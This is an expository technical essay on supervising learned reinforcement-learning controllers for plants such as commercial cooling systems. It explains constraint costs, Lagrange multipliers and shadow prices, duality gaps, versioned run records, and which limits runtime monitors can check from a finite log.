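# What learned controllers must show their supervisors: constraint diagnostics, versioned run records and approval of changes

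## Learned controllers, their limits and their supervisors

A policy is a rule that maps what a system observes to an action. Engineers have long written such rules by hand for automated plants, such as starting a second chiller when the outdoor temperature passes a threshold. A learned controller's policy comes from training instead. An algorithm adjusts a large set of numbers, called weights, until the resulting actions score well on past data or in a simulator. Ordinary software then uses the trained policy to control a real process, such as the temperatures in a cooling plant or the dose from an insulin pump. The learned controller consists of the policy and this software.

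A learned controller needs a supervisor, which here means anyone who oversees it, whether an operator at a console, a reviewer inside the company or a regulator. Supervisors need to know whether the controller keeps to its limits, which version of it took a given action, and whether a changed version may replace the present one. They could learn much of this by reading hand-written rules, but with trained weights they have to rely on the numbers the controller outputs while it runs and the records people keep about it.

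### Written rules and trained weights

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) ran a learned controller and the existing controller on the same equipment at a university and a large mixed-use building, alternating between them daily for three months. The existing controller followed a Sequence of Operations, a set of hand-written rules that determine when each machine starts and stops and what its target is. An engineer can print those rules, find the rule that produced a decision and change it.

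Every five minutes, the learned controller instead took in 50 measurements and generated 100,000 candidate combinations of 12 settings. A group of neural networks predicted each candidate's energy use and its effect on the plant's limits. The software discarded the candidates predicted to violate a limit. From the rest, it chose the one with the best energy forecast or, some of the time, one that would provide new data. The controller used about 9% less energy than the written rules at one site and 13% less at the other. Part of the saving came from running the condenser water colder than the written rules did, which uses more power in the cooling towers but saves more in the chillers. This strategy is not written anywhere in the controller, so Luo and colleagues had to find it by studying the plant's behaviour.

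This difference is especially important in aviation, because its software rules rely heavily on tracing. Developers who follow DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, must link each requirement to the code that implements it, and the code back to a requirement. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that this tracing breaks down for learned controllers because training sets the weights and no requirements document specifies them. The paper also describes the problem as a loss of determinism, which is less convincing, because a network with frozen weights normally returns the same output for the same input. The problem is that developers cannot trace a requirement to the particular weights that fulfil it.

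Formal verification and explanation methods let researchers partly inspect a learned controller. Formal verification proves that a property holds for every input in a stated range, and it has worked on a network for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft. But according to *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), exact verification becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons and needs full access to the weights, which outside parties often lack. Explanation methods highlight the measurements or moments that most influenced a decision. According to *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), they make debugging more efficient, but non-experts can find their output hard to interpret.

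Retraining a controller to improve its behaviour in one condition can also change its behaviour in others. Suppose a very simple controller sets the chilled-water temperature, in degrees Celsius, to 12 minus 0.2 times the outdoor temperature. It sets the water to 6 degrees when it is 30 degrees outside, and to 10 degrees when it is 10 degrees outside. The plant performs poorly on hot afternoons, so the engineers retrain the controller, and the 0.2 becomes 0.22. The hot-afternoon setting drops to 5.4 degrees, as they hoped, but the setting for a mild night also drops, from 10 to 9.8, although nobody had complained about mild nights. If the plant had used a written rule that applied only above 28 degrees outside, the engineers could have edited that rule without affecting mild nights.

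A neural network may have many thousands of weights, each contributing to the output for many inputs, so nobody can see the side effects of a change by inspection, as they could with a single weight. The side effects may be harmless, but somebody has to test for them. *Sequential Recovery Updates for Learned Controllers under Successful-Trajectory Preservation* (2026), which adds new skills to a controller one at a time, tests each updated controller on the whole fixed set of evaluation cases, including disturbances that the update did not target.

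Such changes can be frequent. Luo and colleagues retrained their networks every day on all the data collected so far, and three months of daily retraining yields about ninety sets of weights. During the same experiment, engineers also made several changes to the software that passed commands to the equipment. A version is therefore one particular policy together with the code, settings and limits that shape its behaviour. The files that specify all of these make up its artifact bundle.

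### Rewards, costs and two invented policies

Training needs a measure of success, called the reward. Luo and colleagues used the negative of the energy consumed in each five-minute step. A constraint cost separately measures how much a policy uses up or breaks a stated limit. The limit is either the largest constraint cost that the plant's owner or a rule-maker allows, or a bound on a physical quantity such as temperature. The margin is the distance between the present or predicted value and its limit.

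*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard way to combine rewards with limits on costs. Training looks for the policy π with the largest average total reward, J(π), among those with Jᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every i, where Jᵢ(π) is the average total of the i-th constraint cost and dᵢ is its limit. Many algorithms do this by putting an adjustable weight, called the multiplier, on each cost during training.

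Measuring constraint violations separately from reward is useful because, in a single combined score, a large energy saving can hide an overheated building. A combined score also requires somebody to decide beforehand how much energy a minute of overheating is worth. Luo and colleagues tried to get such penalty values for their plants and found it very hard.

In an invented example, a cooling plant has a temperature limit, and its constraint cost is the number of minutes a day it spends above the limit. The owner allows an average of 1 minute a day. Training has produced two policies. Policy A saves 10 units of energy a day and never exceeds the limit. Policy B saves 16 units a day but spends 3 minutes a day above the limit.

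| What runs | Units saved per day | Minutes above the temperature limit per day | Margin to the allowed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 10 | 0 | 1 minute |
| Policy B | 16 | 3 | −2 minutes |
| Policy B one day in three, Policy A otherwise | 12 | 1 on average | 0 |

The blend in the last row saves 2 units more than Policy A and uses the whole allowance. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a result by Eitan Altman that the best policy under several constraints may have to be partly random, because a blend can exactly reach limits that each pure policy undershoots or overshoots. The same happens here with one limit and two policies.

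It is acceptable only because the owner's limit is an average constraint, a limit on expected or long-run cost that single days may exceed. The plant still spends 3 minutes too hot on every third day. Only Policy A would pass a per-step constraint, which must hold at every moment. The type that applies depends on the harm a violation would do. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque limit of a robot arm as a case for a per-step constraint, since exceeding it even once can ruin the hardware. Real plants have both types. Luo and colleagues worked with 59 limits on settings, which the software could check before sending a command and had to respect without exception. Another 24 limits applied to later sensor readings, and for these the plant's managers tolerated a small amount of violation.

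### Who is asking, and when

The operator has to judge whether the plant is within its limits now and whether to step in. Luo and colleagues' controller issued new commands every five minutes, so an operator would have no time to study a network, and an account of which inputs mattered most would probably be of little use. The margin in degrees and the number of minutes already used up would help. On one of Policy B's days, a temperature alarm alone would mislead, because the owner may have agreed to the excursion.

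Before release, an internal reviewer decides whether a new version may replace the one in use. The reviewer has days rather than minutes, and can run tests and compare versions. Policy B on its own does not meet the plant's limit, however much energy it saves. The reviewer can establish this from test results without knowing anything about the policy's weights, provided the tests resemble the conditions in which the plant will run.

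A regulator or investigator usually arrives after the event and must establish what the controller did on a certain day and whether that broke a rule. The main evidence is the trace, the time-ordered log of observations, actions and results from one run. *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020) adds that the examiner must evaluate the version that was in force at the time of the decision, not the current one. This condition matters a great deal for any controller that retrains. If the log for a hot day in July shows 3 minutes above the limit but does not name the version, nobody can tell whether Policy B behaved as expected or Policy A failed. Some operators log much more than the minimum. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, describes a Facebook system for sending notifications that stores, with each decision, the available actions and the probability the policy gave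 to the one it chose.

This division follows one already used in aviation. *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), distinguishes among a system's developers, the people who approve it, those who work with it and those who later analyse what it did. According to the guidance, approvers and investigators want detailed insight into the system's inner workings, while flight crews and air traffic controllers want explanations suited to the task in hand. The roles overlap in practice, since a regulator may also have to approve a system before its release and then faces the reviewer's question. The guidance left reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind many learned controllers, to a later update. EASA has since released detailed specifications for trustworthy AI for comment.

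### What an observer can establish

A controller and its limits are monitorable if an observer can establish, from what the running system makes observable, whether the controller complies with those limits or violates them. (OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* uses the word differently, for predicting a language model's behaviour, typically by reading its written reasoning.) The idea comes from runtime verification, the study of how to check a system by watching it run. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, describes a monitor as a device that reads a trace step by step and reports that the property holds, that it fails, or that the observations so far are inconclusive. He formally defines a property as monitorable if, whatever the observer has seen so far, some finite continuation of the trace would determine whether the property holds.

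The wording of a limit affects whether a finite trace can show that the limit was met or violated. If the limit is "the temperature never exceeds the limit", one reading above it proves a violation, but no finite run of good readings can prove that the temperature will always stay within it. If the limit is an average of 1 minute of overheating a day over an unlimited future, a finite trace can prove neither. After 30 days with 60 minutes of overheating, the average is 2 minutes a day, but 30 more days without overheating would bring it back to 1. If the owner restates the limit as 30 minutes in each 30-day period, the thirty-first minute proves a violation at once, and compliance can be confirmed at the end of each period.

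Observability can fail too. Bollig describes a system whose faulty and healthy runs produce identical observations, so no monitor could tell them apart. A cooling plant can come close to this by accident. Luo and colleagues recorded measurements every five minutes, so a 3-minute excursion could begin and end between two readings. *Auditable Agents* (2026), which deals with records kept by software agents, similarly concludes that a single missing field can make a whole class of rules uncheckable, regardless of how many events the log contains.

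### Numbers from training and numbers from operation

Much of the confusion about overseeing learned controllers comes from mixing training diagnostics with operating diagnostics. Training diagnostics describe the learning process. They include the reward over time, the error of a prediction network, the constraint cost on training data and the multiplier. Operating diagnostics describe the controlled process while the policy runs. They include the measured temperature, the margin, the minutes used up this month and how often a safety filter (a separate component that blocks or alters an action that would break a limit) has intervened.

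A network can predict accurately and still be useless for choosing a controller's settings. Luo and colleagues trained networks on historical data from the written rules, which had nearly always chosen the same settings. The networks predicted well but often made no use of the settings, because the weather and the load were enough to get the forecast right. Such a network predicts much the same result whatever the settings, so it can't show which are better. The prediction error didn't reveal this problem. The team found it by changing one setting at a time and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers would expect.

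Even a quantity with the same name may differ between the two settings. In Kushwaha and colleagues' formulation, each time step counts for less than the one before it, by a constant factor. With a factor of 0.99 and five-minute steps, a minute of overheating 24 hours ahead counts for about an eighteenth of a minute now. A policy can therefore meet its limit on the discounted total and still exceed an allowance that the owner counts in plain minutes per day. Luo and colleagues used a fixed look-ahead period with no discount, partly because facility managers find it easier to understand.

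Predicted margins fall in between, because they are computed during operation but their accuracy depends entirely on training. The cooling controller computed them for each candidate action and kept an action only if the forecast, plus an allowance for disagreement among its networks, stayed within the limit. This protects the plant only as far as the forecasts are right. Measured values provide a check on the forecasts, but the temperature sensors drifted over the months. Both the learned controller and the written rules also broke some of the limits, sometimes because people had set those limits too tight, so a recorded violation did not by itself show that the controller was at fault.

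Researchers can use theory and controlled experiments to test how useful such numbers are to a supervisor when the true costs are known. Deployed systems provide more direct evidence, but Rawat found that field applications were rare outside games, robotics and language-model training, and that few were adequately documented. The remaining evidence comes from incident investigations, studies of people who supervise automation, and legal rules on records and approval.

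## What a multiplier value does and does not say

Many training algorithms compute a multiplier for every limit. Under certain conditions, it equals the extra reward the controller could gain if its owner relaxed that limit by one unit. These conditions often fail in practice, and even when they hold, a supervisor cannot tell from the multiplier alone whether the controller keeps to its limit.

### From a limit to a penalty

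Researchers usually model repeated decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step the process is in a state s, the policy π picks an action a, and the step earns a reward r(s, a). The probabilities of the next state depend only on s and a. A constrained Markov decision process adds a constraint cost c(s, a) for each step and a limit d on the expected total constraint cost, C(π). The task is to find the policy with the largest expected total reward, J(π), among those with C(π) ≤ d.

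Many algorithms turn the limit into a penalty by working with a combined score called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where λ ≥ 0.

Each unit of cost above the limit lowers the score by the multiplier λ, and each unit below raises it by the same amount. Once λ is fixed, any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can search for the policy with the highest score, because the score is equivalent to a reward of r − λc at each step, plus a constant.

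The invented cooling plant is allowed 1 minute of overheating a day. Policy A saves 10 units with no overheating and scores 10 + λ. Policy B saves 16 units with 3 minutes of overheating and scores 16 − 2λ.

| Multiplier λ | Score of Policy A | Score of Policy B | Favoured policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 16 | B |
| 1 | 11 | 14 | B |
| 2 | 12 | 12 | neither |
| 3 | 13 | 10 | A |

Nobody has to choose λ by hand. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy and updating the multiplier:

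λₖ₊₁ = max(0, λₖ + η(C(πₖ) − d)),

where k counts the rounds of training and η is the step size. The multiplier rises while the cost exceeds the limit and falls while the cost is below it, but never drops under zero. This rule is still in common use, and *SGPC* (2026) presents it as the typical starting point for methods that train a policy and its multiplier together.

Suppose η is 0.5, the multiplier starts at 0, and each round finds the best policy for the present multiplier, with ties going to Policy B. The multiplier goes 0, 1, 2, 3, 2.5, 2, 3, 2.5 and so on. Once it starts to cycle, training picks Policy B in one round and Policy A in the next two. Over a cycle, the plant averages 12 units saved and 1 minute of overheating, which matches the two-to-one blend. But each round produces either A or B, so engineers who stop training and install the latest policy do not get the blend.

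### Other update rules

Real training runs oscillate too. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, explained this by treating the multiplier as the output of a feedback controller. The ordinary update is integral control, which adds up past excesses. The sum takes time to grow when the cost first exceeds the limit, and it stays large for a while after the cost falls. The policy therefore swings between breaking the limit and being too cautious, with the multiplier about a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

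Their alternative is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) rule, a standard design in control engineering:

λ = max(0, K_P(C − d) + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, C − C_prev)).

I is the running sum of excesses, kept at or above zero, and C_prev is the cost in the previous round. The first term responds to the present excess, and the last term responds to a recent rise in cost. Setting K_P and K_D to zero recovers the ordinary update. In simulated robot tasks, the proportional term damped the oscillations.

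Later researchers found less benefit in the PID rule. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between it and a plain Lagrangian method, even after considerable tuning. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) write in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that the PID rule often fails to beat the ordinary update. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes another rule.

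The meaning of a change in the multiplier depends on the rule that updates it. Suppose the measured overheating is 5 minutes a day in one round of training and 2 in the next, against the limit of 1. The ordinary rule with η = 0.5 gives multipliers of 2 and then 2.5. A PID rule with K_P = K_I = 0.5 and K_D = 0 gives 4 and then 3. A falling multiplier means that the latest measured cost was below the limit if the ordinary rule is used, but with the PID rule the multiplier can fall while the cost is still twice the limit.

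### When the penalty can stand in for the limit

The price interpretation depends on how closely the penalised problem matches the original one. For a given λ, let g(λ) be the highest score any policy can reach in the penalised problem. A policy that meets the limit loses nothing through the penalty term, so g(λ) is at least as high as the best reward available within the limit. The smallest value of g(λ) is the tightest of these upper bounds, and the duality gap is the difference between it and the best reward within the limit.

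In the cooling plant, g(λ) is the larger of the two scores in each row of the table. Its minimum is 12, at λ = 2. The two-to-one blend also saves 12 units, so the gap is zero. If the owner insisted on running the same policy every day, the best permissible choice would be Policy A, which saves 10 units, and the gap would be 2.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is zero for constrained reinforcement learning if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy satisfies every limit with room to spare (Slater's condition). The result holds over the full range of possible policies, including random ones.

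The proof generalizes the blending argument. It describes each policy by the share of time, weighted towards the near future, that the process spends in each combination of state and action. Any weighted average of two such descriptions also describes some policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted averages of the original rewards and costs. The best achievable reward, plotted against the limit, is therefore a concave curve, meaning that it never lies below a straight line between two of its points. A known theorem then implies that the gap is zero.

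A neural network can represent only some policies, so a gap may return. Paternain and colleagues bound it by a quantity proportional to ε/(1 − γ), where ε measures the network's error in imitating an arbitrary policy and γ is the discount factor, the weight of each step relative to the one before. With γ = 0.99, the bound multiplies the imitation error by 100. The bound also grows with the size of the multipliers. The error can be made small in principle, but Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that commonly used networks often output only the mean, and sometimes the variance, of an action, so they cannot represent every possible policy.

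The result also assumes one fixed set of probabilities for how the process responds to actions. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example where these probabilities can lie anywhere in a range and the policy must handle the worst case. The duality gap in this example is positive, but becomes zero when the range shrinks to a single value. Engineers who train against a range of possible plant behaviour therefore cannot assume that the gap is zero.

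With a zero gap, an optimal policy π* and an optimal multiplier λ* satisfy a condition called complementary slackness:

λ*(C(π*) − d) = 0.

The multiplier can be positive only if the optimal policy uses the whole allowance, and otherwise it is zero. *Model-based Constrained MDP for Budget Allocation in Sequential Incentive Marketing* (2023) applies this to a spending limit, where the multiplier is zero if even the most expensive policy stays within budget. In the cooling plant, an allowance of 5 minutes would make the multiplier zero, because Policy B could then run every day.

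A multiplier of zero does not prove that a limit has no effect. Suppose two sensors in the same room always give the same reading, and each has its own limit. Any two non-negative multipliers that add up to 2 would be optimal, including 2 for one sensor and 0 for the other.

### The multiplier as a price

Let P(d) be the best reward available under the limit d, and suppose that the owner changes the limit to d + δ. By the definition of g, every policy satisfies

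J(π) ≤ g(λ*) + λ*(C(π) − d).

With a zero gap, g(λ*) equals P(d). A policy that meets the new limit has C(π) − d ≤ δ. Combining these gives

P(d + δ) ≤ P(d) + λ*δ.

This holds whether δ is positive or negative. A straight line with slope λ* therefore touches the curve P at d and never passes below it. If the curve is smooth at d, its slope there must also be λ*, so the multiplier is the reward gained per unit of relaxed limit. Economists call this a shadow price. *Optimal Policy Learning under Budget and Coverage Constraints* (2026) applies the idea to a programme with a limited budget, where the multiplier is the price per unit of cost that a person's expected benefit has to justify.

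In the cooling plant, using Policy A on two days in three and Policy B on the third saves 12 units a day at the present allowance of 1 minute. An allowance of 2 minutes would permit Policy B on two days in three, which saves 14. The extra minute therefore adds 2 units, which is the value of λ*. The owner can also use λ* to work out that tightening the allowance to half a minute would reduce the saving by 1 unit a day.

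The shadow price applies only near the present limit. Between 0 and 3 minutes the plant's best saving is 10 + 2d, but above 3 minutes it stays at 16, because neither policy saves more than that. At exactly 3 minutes the curve has a corner, and any multiplier from 0 to 2 is optimal. A training run could therefore end with a multiplier of 2 even though relaxing the limit further would not increase the saving. *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem* (2019) covers the general case and concludes that the multiplier is then only an upper bound on the shadow price.

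A very large multiplier on a "never exceed" limit, where the allowance is zero, may result from violations early in training. No policy can overheat the plant for less than 0 minutes, so Slater's condition fails, and every multiplier of 2 or more is optimal. The cost is also never below the limit, so the ordinary update can never lower the multiplier, and each accidental violation during training raises it permanently.

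### What the number leaves out

At λ = 2, Policy A, Policy B and every blend of them score 12. A supervisor who knows only that training ended at λ = 2 cannot tell whether the plant will spend 0 or 3 minutes a day above its temperature limit. More training would not help, because 2 is the correct value. The supervisor has to check the plant's daily time above the limit under the policy that the engineers installed.

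The multiplier's size also depends on the units. If the engineers count overheating in seconds, the allowance becomes 60 seconds and the multiplier becomes 2/60, or about 0.033 units of energy per second, even though the plant has not changed. Likewise, Stooke and colleagues point out that multiplying every reward by a constant multiplies the optimal λ by the same constant. Engineers therefore cannot conclude that a temperature limit with a multiplier of 5 matters more than a humidity limit with a multiplier of 0.1.

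Some software rescales the multiplier or the quantities around it. Stooke and colleagues divide the combined score by 1 + λ to keep the training steps from getting too large, and plot u = λ/(1 + λ) in one of their charts. The plant's multiplier of 2 would appear there as 0.67. They also describe a version that continually rescales the cost so that reward and cost have equal influence on the policy when λ is 1. This makes training easier to tune, but it pushes the best multiplier towards 1 regardless of how much energy the plant uses to meet the limit, so the logged value no longer measures that trade-off in the plant's units.

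During training, the multiplier also depends on the step size and on all earlier rounds. In the example above, it reached 1 after one round with η = 0.5. With η = 0.1, it would take five rounds to reach 1 and would then settle into a cycle between 2 and 2.2 instead of between 2 and 3. A reviewer who receives one value from the middle of a run cannot tell how much of it is due to the difficulty of meeting the limit and how much to the step size and earlier rounds.

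The changing multiplier also makes other training numbers harder to compare. Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023), in *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, note that every update to the multiplier changes the reward that the algorithm is trying to maximise, so earlier estimates of future reward become less accurate. In the table, Policy B's score falls from 14 to 10 as λ rises from 1 to 3, although the policy stays the same. A chart of the combined score could therefore show a decline that the controller's behaviour did not cause.

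Tabas and colleagues also examine what the method limits when several controllers share a constraint, such as buildings whose combined demand affects the voltage at a common grid connection. The usual penalty controls only the expected cost and does not bound the probability or severity of a violation. In the cooling plant, 3 minutes of overheating every third day and 30 minutes every thirtieth day both average one minute a day, so they incur the same penalty at any multiplier, even though the longer episode could do far more damage.

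Tabas and colleagues propose changing the cost instead. Each step counts as 1 if the voltage goes outside a chosen tolerance and 0 otherwise. A limit on the average cost then bounds the probability of going outside the tolerance, with more weight on the near future. The multiplier sets the penalty per unit of that probability, which is another reason to state what the cost measures.

Once engineers freeze the weights and install the policy, an ordinary multiplier has no further role. The policy uses temperatures and loads to choose settings, and λ is not one of its inputs. If λ was 2 when training ended, the recorded value is still 2 during a heat wave in which the plant overheats every afternoon. An operator's screen would show the same λ throughout, whereas measured costs and margins would change with the plant.

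### Multipliers that stay live

For some tasks, freezing a policy trained at the best multiplier gives the wrong behaviour. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows this with three locations, R0, R1 and R2. An agent at R0 must move to R1 or R2, and from either of those it may stay or return to R0. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of R1 and R2, and as much of the rest as possible at R0. Choosing between the two options at each location with equal probability solves the task, with a third of the time spent in each place.

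No fixed weighting of the rewards makes this policy the only optimal one. Let each step earn 1 at R0, λ₁ at R1 and λ₂ at R2. If both multipliers are below 1, the best policy returns to R0 at every opportunity and spends half its time there, which leaves too little time for R1 and R2. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the best policy stays at R1 forever, and the same holds for R2 when λ₂ is above 1 and larger than λ₁. If both equal 1, every step earns the same reward, so every policy is optimal, including one that never visits R2.

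This is consistent with the zero duality gap. At λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the Lagrangian gives the correct best value, a third of the time at R0, but doesn't identify a policy that achieves it. The cooling plant has the same difficulty at λ = 2. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues expect this difficulty to be widespread, because constrained problems often need random policies, while a problem with one combined reward always has a non-random solution.

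Their remedy is to make the multipliers an input to the policy. During training, the policy learns what to do at many different multiplier values. In operation its weights stay frozen, but the software keeps updating the multipliers from the measured results. When the agent has spent too little time at R1, λ₁ rises above 1 and the policy switches to staying at R1. Under assumptions that include the existence of a policy that meets every limit with some margin, the long-run averages meet the limits with probability one. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount proportional to the step size of the multiplier updates. In a larger simulation with four regions to monitor, all 100 test runs met the requirements.

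These multipliers change as the controller runs, and Calvo-Fullana and colleagues interpret them as a memory of the accumulated shortfall. As long as a multiplier has not hit zero, it equals its starting value plus the step size times the total excess so far. If the cooling plant's multiplier started at 0 with η = 0.5 and the plant ran Policy B for three days, the plant would use 9 minutes against an allowance of 3, and the multiplier would be 3. Dividing by 0.5 gives the 6 excess minutes. An operator could read those minutes more easily from a running total, but the multiplier also gives some indication of how strongly the controller will now favour caution. It moves up and down even when the plant and its limit stay the same, so it is no longer a stable measure of how much loosening the limit would improve performance.

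In *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026) also update a multiplier, λ, while the trained weights stay fixed. An added component of the network predicts the immediate cost ĉ of each action. The software multiplies the action's original probability by exp(−λĉ), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If two actions are equally likely and have scaled predicted costs of 0 and 1, raising λ from 0 to 2 cuts the probability of the second action from 50% to about 12%.

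The multiplier starts at zero in each deployment, changes after each episode according to the measured cost, and cannot exceed a preset maximum. In all five simulated environments, Kwon and colleagues' method had a lower average cost than the method it extends, but in four of them it also had a lower final reward. They prove that a higher multiplier never raises the expected predicted cost for a fixed history. They do not guarantee that the actual cost falls or that the controller meets its budget, because the prediction covers only the next step. Because the multiplier changes, a controller with the same weights can behave differently on different days, so an investigator would need the multiplier's value at the time of each action.

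A user can also set a multiplier directly. *CLAUSE* (Zhao, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes a learned system that gathers evidence for answering questions. One trained version accepts either hard budgets or fixed multipliers for steps and text, so a multiplier in that system's log may be a user's setting rather than a result of training.

### A multiplier for every state

A single multiplier applies the same penalty in every state, which suits an average constraint but not a limit that must hold in each state. Zhang and colleagues argue that it tends to make a controller too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Some algorithms therefore train a second neural network that outputs a multiplier for each state. If engineers keep this network after training, its output changes with the plant's state, even if its weights are frozen.

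In driving, *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) interprets a multiplier of zero as a sign that the car's state is safe, and treats any value above a chosen threshold as infinite. This interpretation is closer to what an operator wants because it is about the current situation. But the multiplier still comes from a trained network, so it can be wrong in states that were rare in training.

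Such networks are also harder to train than a single multiplier. The multiplier still lags behind changes in the policy, and adjusting it for one state also changes it for similar states, so a penalty for an obstacle can spread to the safe ground beside it. When the policy changes and the robot stops visiting a dangerous area, the network may also lose the penalty it had learned there.

To reduce these problems, Zhang and colleagues add a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect immediately while the multiplier is still adjusting. They also compute a target multiplier for each sampled state and train the network to match it. On eight simulated tasks, their method trained more steadily than the earlier multiplier network. Their proof of convergence assumes that the network can match its targets exactly, that the total reward is concave in the policy and that the measure of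 constraint violation is convex in it. Neural-network controllers do not generally satisfy these assumptions. Paternain and colleagues avoided them by averaging over shares of time, but Zhang and colleagues say that this approach is difficult to extend to infinitely many multipliers.

They also plot the multipliers as maps of risk. As a simulated robot moves faster, the values around an obstacle rise, because the robot needs more room to brake. The earlier network instead gave almost uniformly high values at high speed. It is encouraging that the maps make physical sense, but they are weaker evidence than a comparison of multiplier values with how often violations actually occur. A supervisor who had only the earlier network's map might have trusted its uniformly high values.

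Training may also not require a separate multiplier for each state. *EigenSafe* (2025) acknowledges that its multiplier should in theory depend on the state and action, but uses a single number because that enforced the constraint well enough. A developer can therefore have good reason to train with a single multiplier, even though it gives supervisors no information about particular states.

### Whether to disclose multipliers

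Multipliers are most useful to an internal reviewer who is deciding whether the limits are sensible. In a plant with dozens of limits, a positive multiplier at the end of a stable run suggests that its limit is reducing the reward, and the multiplier's size gives a rough idea of how much. Luo and colleagues found that people had set some of their cooling plants' limits too tight. Comparable multipliers could help managers decide which limits to re-examine, although a high multiplier is no reason to relax a limit that protects people or equipment.

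A multiplier that keeps growing can also be a sign that no policy can meet the limit. Suppose that in hot weather even the most cautious policy spends 1.5 minutes a day above the temperature limit. Every round then exceeds the allowance by at least 0.5 minutes, and with η = 0.5 the multiplier rises by at least 0.25 each time without end. Paternain and colleagues associate an infeasible problem with an infinite multiplier. But a multiplier can also keep growing because training has not yet found a compliant policy, or because the allowance is zero and accidental violations keep adding to it. A cap like the one Kwon and colleagues use would hide the growth. The reviewer should therefore check the lowest constraint cost that any policy reached before concluding that the limit is impossible to meet.

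The case against disclosing multipliers is that they are easy to misread and partly redundant. Someone may take a low value as evidence of safety when it reflects a change of units or an early stage of training. Under the ordinary update, a complete multiplier history also adds little to the cost history. A rise from 2 to 3 with η = 0.5 means the measured excess was 2 minutes, so the developer could have reported a cost of 3 minutes instead. The cost is the better number to disclose to operators and to regulators checking compliance.

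A developer who discloses multipliers should state the units of the reward and the cost, the discount factor and the period the totals cover. The record should also include any scaling of the reward, cost or multiplier, and the exact update rule with its step sizes, starting value and cap. It should give the multiplier's full history as well as its final value, with the measured cost and limit for each round, so that a reviewer can see whether the multiplier had settled and which policy the engineers took from the run. If the multiplier keeps changing in operation, the trace should include its history too.

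## What constraint costs and margins can reveal during operation

Measured constraint costs and margins change as the plant changes, but how much supervisors can conclude from them depends on how the limit is worded, which kind of margin the software computes and how many comparable days the log covers.

### Verdicts from an unfinished log

*The Infinite, in Finite Time* (Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor, 2026) defines a monitor's verdict on a limit by how the trace observed so far could continue. The verdict is "true" if every infinite continuation satisfies the limit, "false" if every continuation violates it, and "unknown" otherwise. The observed part of the trace is called a good prefix in the first case and a bad prefix in the second. If it is an ugly prefix, the verdict stays "unknown" because no further observation can make the prefix good or bad.

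Researchers disagree about which limits count as monitorable. A weak definition, often attributed to Pnueli and Zaks, requires at least one good or bad prefix to exist. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart allow no ugly prefixes, so a verdict must always remain possible, as in Bollig's definition. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2019) shows that Pnueli and Zaks's definition can be read either way.

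Suppose a plant's rules say that every alarm must eventually be acknowledged. Any finite log could continue in a way that satisfies this rule or in a way that breaks it, so every finite log is ugly and a monitor is useless. If the rule set a deadline of 15 minutes, a monitor could report a violation as soon as an acknowledgement missed it. Now suppose the rule is that an engineer signs off the plant on its first day or every alarm is eventually acknowledged. A signature on the first day satisfies the rule whatever happens later, so the rule is monitorable in the weak sense. Without that signature, every later log is ugly, so the rule fails the stricter definition.

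Even the stricter definition does not guarantee that a monitor will catch every violation. Suppose a rule requires that the temperature never exceed the limit and that the plant eventually complete a self-test. A monitor can always still reach a verdict, because one reading above the limit would prove a violation. But a plant that stays within the limit and never completes the test also breaks the rule, and no finite log can prove that. Aceto and colleagues call a monitor violation-complete if it flags every violating trace. The temperature rule alone allows such a monitor, provided the sensors miss nothing, because each violation happens at a definite moment. Regulators should therefore ask specifically for violation-completeness.

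Whether a constraint can be monitored also depends on what the observer can see. Bollig defines monitorability relative to one observer and to a model of what the system can do. If a limit forbids more than 10 minutes of continuous overheating, an operator with minute-by-minute readings can check it, but a regulator who receives only a daily total of 20 minutes cannot tell two permitted 10-minute stretches from one forbidden 20-minute stretch.

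### Averages and expected costs

A finite log can never determine a long-run average. *Safety and Liveness of Quantitative Properties and Automata* (Boker, Henzinger and colleagues, 2023) shows that a finite log can, however, refute any wrong "at most" or "at least" claim about a discounted total. With a discount factor of 0.99 per five-minute step, continuous overheating from the fourth day onwards would add less than 0.1 minutes to the total. Three days of data therefore almost determine the total, so it is of little use to an owner worried about next summer.

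The expected cost used in training is harder still to measure, because it is an average over all the runs a policy might produce, weighted by their probabilities. The log contains only one of those runs, so a supervisor can only estimate it. *Quantitative and Approximate Monitoring* (Henzinger and Saraç, 2021) extends the theory to monitors that output a number and can improve it with each observation. It also proves that for some quantities, each additional stored number makes the estimate more precise.

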